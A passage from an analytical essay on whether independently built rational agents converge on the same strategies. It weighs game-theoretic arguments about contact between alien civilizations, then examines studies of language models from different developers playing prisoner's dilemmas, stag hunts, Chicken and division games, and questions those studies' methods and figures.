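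Ou chose the settings, so these percentages aren't estimates for real civilizations. But they show that agents with the same rule can behave very differently depending on their relative strength. An observer who saw two equally strong agents leave each other alone could easily conclude that the species was peaceful, and be wrong about how it treats weaker agents.

### Fear, unseen neighbours and retaliation

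Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis expect contact to be dangerous because the two sides can't communicate. Fear may push both toward the risk-dominant strategy and end in mutual destruction, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap. They conclude that spreading news of another civilization's location would be dangerous.

In Ou's game, however, a lack of communication doesn't produce the trap by itself. If strikes succeed only 30 percent of the time and 10 percent of civilizations are hostile, waiting is the safer choice even with no communication. The prediction also depends on frightened strangers choosing the risk-dominant strategy, which common knowledge of rationality alone doesn't imply.

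Six years later, Jebari reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. Suppose we think civilizations are equally likely to be common or rare, and that our chance of finding one within 100 light years is 1/2 if they are common and 1/10,000 if they are rare. Finding one would then make them 5,000 times as likely to be common as rare. If many civilizations live close together without destroying each other, something may be restraining them. Both sides could then avoid the trap by assuming that the other is unlikely to attack.

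Finding a living neighbour is weaker evidence that civilizations show restraint than that they are numerous. Our own survival is weak evidence of restraint, because a destroyed civilization would not be here to ask. The neighbour's survival is somewhat better evidence, since we could have found ruins instead. But others might have spared the neighbour because of something we lack, such as an alliance, or civilizations might survive because they are hidden from each other. The neighbour would also have to make the same inference about us.

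A large number of civilizations doesn't guarantee restraint either. In 2026, Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau applied the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but each would prefer that someone else did. Suppose every civilization gains 10 if a newcomer is destroyed, and any civilization that strikes gives up 2 of that. In the equilibrium where all follow the same rule, each civilization faces a 2/10 chance that none of the others strikes, which makes striking and waiting equally attractive. With two potential attackers, at least one strikes 96 percent of the time. As their number grows, each becomes less likely to strike, but the chance that at least one does never falls below 80 percent.

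Korhonen argues that fear of retaliation would prevent most unprovoked attacks. An attacker must find every settlement, hit them all and leave nobody able to strike back. By the time its weapons arrive, its information is centuries old, and the victim may have colonized other systems or developed better defences. Even a small group of survivors could eventually rebuild. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1 percent annual growth. (It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, or 700 at 2 percent, but either is short on a galactic scale.)

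Other civilizations might also see the attack and decide that the attacker is too dangerous to leave alone. An advanced civilization might even create a primitive-looking decoy, or watch a real newcomer, to see who attacks.

Korhonen puts these risks into one formula. The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every target, hits them, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party willing to act against it. If it is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is

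1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185,

and at 90 percent it is 0.34. Multiplying the four probabilities treats them as independent. If the same bad intelligence would cause all four to fail together, the first figure could be as low as 0.05, and if they never fail together, it is 0.20.

For comparison, Korhonen takes a common view that the ability to destroy ten cities is enough for nuclear deterrence. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 percent of the population. An 18.5 percent chance of losing everything is a larger expected loss than that. But the formula covers only the risk of attacking. If a civilization thinks a neighbour it leaves alone has a 30 percent chance of destroying it, it may reasonably prefer an 18.5 percent chance of destruction in a counterattack.

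Korhonen's main answer is that a civilization too advanced to be harmed has no security reason to attack, while one that could be harmed must fear retaliation. Ou's second simulation covers the case in between, where civilizations are strong now but might not be later. In that simulation, the possibility of sudden technological jumps raised the share of neighbours that peaceful civilizations struck from 18 to 36 percent.

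The two also differ about signals. Korhonen considers messages fairly low-risk, because a paranoid listener has to suspect a trap. He worries more about probes. A 1,000-kilogram probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded, and its target cannot know that it was sent for research. Korhonen also acknowledges that aliens might consider it a sacred duty to eliminate "inferior" species whatever the risk. Such aliens could still be rational in the sense used here.

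### Appearing similar

Another guide is a theory from psychology called subjective expected relative similarity. Each player estimates the probability that the other will make the same choice, then decides as an evidential reasoner would. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, the player cooperates when that probability is above 5/7.

The theory's proponents tested it on 100,000 games between humans and extraterrestrials, each with two options per side and payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 100. They varied each side's estimate of the probability that the two sides would match, using eleven levels from 0 to 1. Humans did best on average when they put this probability at 0.5 and the extraterrestrials put it at 1. The proponents therefore recommend messages that make us seem similar, using neutral patterns and leaving out human goals, biology, history and culture, which might reveal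 differences.

This advice looks less friendly in a single prisoner's dilemma. If we assume a match with probability 0.5, we are treating the other side's choice as a coin toss. We would then expect 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating, so we would defect. The extraterrestrials, certain that we will do what they do, would cooperate, leaving us with 5 and them with 0.

The result also depends on only one side using the strategy. If both sides try to seem similar while assuming a match with probability 0.5, both defect and get a payoff of 1. The proponents recognize that extraterrestrials might have reached the same conclusion and already be sending such messages, perhaps for strategic reasons. If everyone sends them, the messages carry no information about who will cooperate, so convergence on this strategy would make it fail.

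The average over random games is also a weak guide to a real encounter, because it treats every payoff from 0 to 100 as equally likely, and we have no reason to think contact would resemble a random draw. The proponents themselves suggest more cautious decision rules, because humanity may have more to lose from contact than to gain.

### Parties that nobody has seen

These arguments differ partly because they allow different parties to act. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, compares sixteen analyses of whether to strike a newly found neighbour. Nine are about civilizations and seven come from the study of human conflict. Ten of them assume a known set of players throughout. The sixteen are not a representative sample, but the comparison helps explain why their conclusions differ:

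| Analysis | Who can act | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis | The two sides | Fear may lead both to strike |
| Ou, two-player game | The two sides | Striking is safer if strikes usually succeed |
| Ou, first simulation | The two sides and others who may see a strike | Striking usually dies out |
| Jebari and Asker | The two sides and many unseen ones | Expect restraint and do not strike first |
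| Korhonen | The two sides, their relatives and unseen witnesses | An unprovoked strike is too risky |

Adding unseen parties tends to favour restraint in these analyses, because in most of them those parties are witnesses who punish aggression. Chao Yu argued in 2015 that the safest course is to hide and leave others alone, since a more advanced party might come looking for whoever attacked. But unseen parties could also attack anyone who tries to make friends, or remove the threat before it matters. Dam asks how well any recommendation holds up if we allow all of these possibilities.

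In Dam's model, an agent has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as many steps as possible. It can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby, and the parties it has missed may attack or help it, or strike the neighbour, possibly in response to what the agent does.

Dam's main example is a neighbour that is known to be an aggressor and will attack in every step after the first. The agent gets through a step with probability 0.9 if nobody attacks. The neighbour's attack destroys it 99 percent of the time, so it gets through a step under attack with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Its own strike destroys the neighbour with probability 0.9. Over three steps, and with nobody else involved, the expected number of steps at whose start the agent still exists is

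1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.009) ≈ 2.63

if it strikes in the first step, and

1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.009 ≈ 1.91

if it does neither. Striking therefore gains it about 0.722 steps.

Now suppose that unseen parties destroy the aggressor before it can attack. They then protect the agent if it has done nothing, and attack it if it has struck. In the most extreme version, doing nothing gives almost 2.8 steps and striking only about 1.9, so striking loses nearly 0.9 steps. If the agent gives this case probability *w* and otherwise expects nobody to interfere, striking is better on average when

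0.722(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w*, that is, when *w* < 0.445.

Dam proves that no other behaviour by unseen parties weakens the case for striking more. If the agent thinks the probability that an unseen party will act at all is at most 0.445, it should strike, whatever else it believes about them. Above that probability, whether it should strike depends on its other beliefs.

The threshold falls as the agent looks further ahead. It is 0.398 with six steps after the first and 0.039 with two hundred. The agent has a 10 percent chance of being lost in every step even if nobody attacks, so striking can't extend its life much beyond ten steps on average. Unseen helpers might keep it alive for nearly all two hundred, so a course that attracts help could be worth far more. If the agent can rule out help, the threshold stays almost the same, at 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474 for the three horizons.

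Unless the agent knows that every other course would destroy it, the threshold is below one half for all three courses, including collaboration and doing neither, so Dam's result is not an argument for peace. The case for collaboration is stronger if nobody else would help. In Dam's example, a reliable partner protects the agent from everything except unseen attackers, and the two have sixty steps ahead of them after the first. The partnership gives about 55 steps in total, compared with about 10 for doing neither. Ruling out help from unseen parties raises the threshold for collaborating from 0.459 to 0.85.

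Long distances also make the agent's decision more secure, because distant unseen parties can't respond quickly. For the aggressor with six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no unseen party can respond before the third of those steps, and to 0.768 if none can before the fifth. But the agent can only assume such a delay, because it can't be certain that nobody is closer.

Two independently built agents could therefore know everything about each other and still act differently. Suppose both face the aggressor in the three-step example and consider the same extreme case, but differ only in their beliefs about parties neither has ever seen. One gives the extreme case a probability of 0.3 and strikes, because striking gains it 0.235 steps on average. The other gives the case a probability of 0.6 and does nothing, because striking would lose it 0.25 steps on average.

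A strike reveals the attacker, but whether this puts it in more danger, as is commonly warned, depends on who is watching. Dam gives an example with a neighbour that poses no threat and two unseen enemies, one strong and one weak. The strong enemy already knows where the agent is, but the weak one finds it only if it strikes. Each enemy can attack once and wants to destroy as much as it can. If the agent does nothing, the strong enemy attacks it. If it strikes the neighbour, the weak enemy attacks first. The strong one then has less reason to expect that the agent will still be there, and finds a better target elsewhere. Over seven steps, the agent can expect to last 4.87 steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example is little guide to how often exposure would protect anyone, but it rules out a proof that exposure always makes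 an agent less safe.

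## Test the prediction on language models from different developers

Language models from different developers are the closest thing to independently built agents that researchers can observe in large numbers. They are not independent in the sense used so far, because they learn from much the same human text by similar methods. The convergence prediction should therefore pass a test on them more easily than a test on agents that were built independently.

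### What a fair test needs

A fair test pairs each model with other models and with copies of itself. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on how to train programs to work with unfamiliar partners, records the results of such pairings in a cross-play matrix, with one row and one column for each program. It treats a convention as a set of strategies that work well together, like speaking English, and notes that an adaptive program may belong to several such sets.

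Suppose three models play the stag hunt many times. A always hunts stag, B always hunts hare, and C starts with stag and then copies its partner's last move. After the first round, the row model gets:

| Stag hunt | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In self-play, all three coordinate perfectly. Only the pairing of A with B shows that two of them are incompatible.

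A test also has to record which choices occurred together, not just how often each model chose an action. Suppose two models each hold in half of their rounds of Chicken. They average 3 each if they take turns holding, 2.25 if each tosses a coin, and 1.5 if they always hold in the same rounds.

Researchers should also shuffle the options and give them neutral names. Some models tend to choose the first option listed, as the focal-point experiments showed, and two models with that bias would make the same choice for reasons unrelated to the game. Changing the payoff scale and the language checks whether a result depends on the game itself or on how it is worded. Every model should face the same opponents, because a model that reciprocates cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do.

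### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The 51,906 trials produced 826,990 decisions. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves and gave the number of rounds, usually ten. The options were labelled with neutral letters such as J and F, which changed between trials.

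Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The plan was five trials for each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each.

The coefficient of variation measures how much the models' average scores varied. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a higher value means more disagreement. Affonso doesn't report it for cooperation, but the published rates give a value of about 0.52.

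| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation | 0.015 | 0.715 | 0.52 |

Strategic depth measures how many steps a model takes in reasoning about others. In one game used to measure it, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, someone who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to 0. The models also came close to the theoretical benchmarks in matching pennies and in an auction where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy.

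Theory gives a clear answer in these games, so rationality alone should be enough to produce the agreement. Cooperation rates, however, ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

### Developers and generations

According to Affonso, the best predictor of how much a model cooperates is its developer. Cooperation rates for Anthropic's four frontier models ranged only from 69.0 to 71.5 percent, though its two cheaper Haiku models were near 40 percent. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

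The evidence for a developer effect is weaker than this suggests. Averaging each developer's models gives about 60 percent for Anthropic, 35 for Google and 30 for OpenAI. (The paper's summary gives 55, 32 and 28, which doesn't match its figures for individual models.) The differences between these averages account for only about 36 percent of the variance among the 20 models. The rest is between models from the same developer. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 53.7 percent, is much closer to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 56.2, than to OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano.

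Affonso also compared the wording of the models' explanations. Anthropic's models formed a recognizable cluster, but OpenAI's were typically closer to another developer's models than to each other. When Anthropic's models were excluded, the wording was no more alike among models from the same developer than among models from different developers.

Cooperation rose over successive versions of Google's Flash models, from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 28.5 percent in version 2.5 and 56.8 percent in version 3. It fell over successive versions of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5. Affonso emphasizes a larger fall for OpenAI, from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, but this exaggerates the change because it compares a Mini model with a later, smaller Nano model. Neither trend holds across the developer's full range, since the larger GPT-5.4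 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7 percent.

If better reasoning made models converge on one strategy, newer generations should behave more alike than older ones. Instead, the cooperation rates of Google's and OpenAI's small models crossed between generations. Extended reasoning also made little difference. Turning it on changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8 to 39.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5 to 26.5 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for its ordinary model V3.

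### Three ways to play the last round

The models disagreed most clearly at the end of the ten-round games. These are their cooperation rates, in percent:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

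Affonso distinguishes language models that cooperate to the end, those that cooperate until defection can no longer be punished, and those that defect throughout. Gemini 3 Pro's play resembles that of the rational player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who builds a reputation for cooperating and defects at the end. GPT-4.1, from a different developer, shows the same pattern.

The case for defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on beliefs about the other agent, so the models should have been most likely to agree there. But their published cooperation rates for round 10 ranged from 0 to 59 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperating most. These rates pool ten games, though, including a commons game and a game about a crowded bar, where neither choice always earns more.

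A model may also value something besides points. Claude mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its explanations, even in the last round. If it really values fairness, cooperating can be rational for it. The models would then be playing different games despite seeing the same numbers. But strangers would differ in their values too, so this explanation doesn't support the prediction that strangers will behave alike.

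### What happened when the models met

In cross-play, most of the 16 models cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less, so a model's self-play score was usually an upper limit on how much it would cooperate with others. Models that usually cooperated did so less when paired with defectors.

The models were more compatible in the division game. In cross-play, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total, and cooperative models did not demand less than others. Two average demands from this range would nearly always add up to no more than the total, though two models that each demanded 32 percent would leave 36 percent unclaimed. One would also expect systems trained on human writing, in which even splits are common, to demand about half or less.

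Most models also behaved alike in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 had a risk-taking score below 0.09, so they almost always yielded. Both players yielding avoids a crash but is not an equilibrium. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, by contrast, no model ever made a concession. The same kind of model can yield or refuse to yield depending on how the researcher presents the conflict.

### Problems with the comparison

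The range from 1.5 to 71.5 percent compares models that faced different opponents. In the rounds that Affonso used to measure reciprocity, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had just cooperated 72 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano's only 31 percent. Claude cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent after defection. With GPT-5 Nano's mix of opponents, it would have cooperated at a rate of about

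0.31 × 0.928 + 0.69 × 0.045 ≈ 0.32.

This probably overcorrects, since opponents such as tit for tat were responding to the model's own moves. But 32 percent is still far above 1.5, so the divergence is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The agreement on coordination is harder to interpret, because similar coordination rates don't show that the models choose the same equilibrium. The coordination rate is the share of rounds in which both players chose the same option. A model that always hunts stag and a model that always hunts hare would each score 1 when playing a copy of itself, but they would score 0 when playing each other. If a model matches an opponent that always picks the same option, that shows only that the model can learn from experience. Affonso also counts matching pennies as a coordination game, although one player wants the choices to differ.

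The cooperation measure has a similar problem. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 0. Players who take turns defecting average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but they would score as only half cooperative on this measure.

Sample sizes were uneven too, ranging from 56 cooperation trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small samples matter most when the differences between models are small. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate after a defection (about 5 of 181 times for Gemini and 8 of 179 for Claude), yet Affonso classes Gemini as a grudge-holder and Claude as a more forgiving reciprocator.

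The study is a single-author preprint, and some of its statements don't fit its data. For example, it says that a firm replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The published rates imply that GPT-5 Mini defects in about 94 percent of rounds and GPT-4o Mini in about 50 percent, so the new model would defect less than twice as often.

### Earlier tests of repeated play

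The format of Affonso's prompts comes from Elif Akata and colleagues, who published a study of language models in repeated games in 2025. Their best-known results concern GPT-4, a model from 2023. It did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection by its partner made it defect for the rest of the game. In a game like the concert one, it kept choosing its own favourite when its partner alternated between the two options, even though it could recognize the pattern. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

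Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here. Most tournaments had 24 players: two copies of each of ten fixed strategies and of two language models. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and the others lost them. After each round, the game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

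These probabilities give the next round a weight of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation between rational players only if this weight is at least 0.5, which is true in the first two settings but not the last.

The models nearly always survived, but they played differently. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to changing conditions. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative and did very badly among hostile opponents. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the final tournament, was the most willing to restore cooperation after a defection, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when the two met. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long the game might last and which strategy the opponent was using, so they could consider the same things and still play differently.

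Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their four core conditions only once, so chance could account for some of their results. However, GPT-4o Mini was also more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's study. The order reversed in the next generation, when Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. These styles seem to belong to particular models, and the developer's identity is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

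### The same game in different units

Rational agents that care only about the payoffs should play a game the same way whatever units the payoffs are in. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* with five models, each playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The payoffs were penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector and 10 for the player who cooperated. They multiplied the penalties by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages, for 10,000 games in total.

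Every model's cooperation changed with the scale:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. A ranking of models by cooperation can therefore depend on a choice of units that should make no difference. Changing the scale also often made some models more cooperative and others less, so their average hides much of the effect.

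In every model, the effect of scale also varied by a factor of about two across prompt languages. Differences in wording may explain some of this variation, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but then told the models to maximize a reward. Within each language, the wording stayed the same as the scale changed, so it doesn't explain the scale effect itself.

Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales this reversed for Claude and Gemini, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Han and colleagues don't know why. Their results show that a cooperation rate describes a model together with its prompt, and this also applies to the rates Affonso measured.

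Some newer models have done well in self-play. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models in games with two to ten actions and scored them on a scale where 0 is the lowest payoff in a Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best possible result. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games, while open-weight models varied widely. Games that require players to choose different actions were the hardest, as one would expect for identical players who can't tell their roles apart.

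These scores are weak evidence of how a model would do against models that aren't copies of it. Copies can score higher than they would in an equilibrium because they tend to make the same choice. In Chicken, for example, both may yield, but an opponent that doesn't yield would exploit either of them.

### What shared training does to the evidence

Similarity between models seems to help them work together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. They gave the models the same texts and measured how similarly each pair represented those texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs then played four games, including five rounds of dividing a dollar and a game in which one model guesses the other's secret word from a one-word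 hint.

More similar pairs cooperated better. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66 percent higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for model size and differences in ability. It was strongest for similarity in the models' early layers, which suggests that similar representations of word meaning may be an important part of the effect.

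Models from the same family were usually more alike than models from different families, but the least similar pair, with a similarity score of 0.106, was two Gemma models from Google. All the models tested had some human text in common, so the experiment can't show how models with none would do. But if cooperation falls as similarity falls even among these models, we have little reason to expect agents with much less in common to cooperate easily.

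Shared training also makes agreement weak evidence for rational convergence. Suppose rational convergence would make models agree in some game 95 percent of the time, while shared text and methods alone would make them agree 80 percent of the time. Agreement multiplies the odds in favour of rational convergence by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while disagreement multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 1/4. These numbers are invented, but agreement is weak evidence whenever the models would probably have agreed without rational convergence.

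The models' similar demands in the division game are therefore weak evidence of what two alien species would ask for. Their differences in cooperation are more informative. If systems that learned from many of the same books still range from near-constant defection to cooperation in the last round, intelligence and shared knowledge are not enough to produce one strategy. This counts against the strong claim that all capable agents end up cooperating, or that all end up defecting, but not against narrower claims, such as that rational players will secure the value of a zero-sum game.

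### Whether the models are rational agents

A defender of convergence can reply that language models are not yet rational agents in the theory's sense, so differences between them don't refute it. The results on payoff scales support this reply. Han and colleagues note that the choices could still be rational if a model gives weight to something that doesn't change with the penalties, such as staying loyal to its partner. But a model that put a fixed value on cooperating should cooperate most when the penalties are smallest, because defecting then reduces its penalty the least. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok instead cooperated much less at the smallest scales than at ordinary ones.

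Affonso found another strange pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated 14 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22 percent after its opponent defected. An opponent could exploit this by defecting.

In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could anticipate each other in a larger group. In their basic example, six scholars decide whether to attend a conference. They value the trip itself at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each gains 0.5 for every other person who attends, and attending costs 4.4. The scholars at 5 and 6 will go whatever the others do. The trip is then worth 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 to the scholar at 4, who also goes. That makes it worth 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 to the scholar at 3, who goes too. The scholar at 2 would get only 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 and stays home, as does the scholar at 1. Scholars who know all six values and know that the others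 are rational can therefore each work out, without communicating, who will attend.

In the experiment, 50 agents based on GPT-5 forecast how many would take part at various prices. They forecast too few at low prices and too many at high ones, and their forecasts didn't converge even when they could see earlier rounds. The forecasts moved closer together when past attendance had risen or fallen steadily, but not when it had been irregular. Even though the agents all ran on the same model, they did not reach the common expectation that the theory predicts.

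The reply is therefore reasonable, but if the models are not rational enough for their disagreement about cooperation to count against the convergence view, their agreement in auctions and matching pennies can't count as evidence for it either. The defender would also have to show that models become more alike as they become more rational. Affonso's comparisons of model generations and reasoning settings show no such trend in cooperation, though they are too rough to rule one out. None of these studies includes the most capable models available in October 2026, and the nine frontier models in Affonso's study never played each other.
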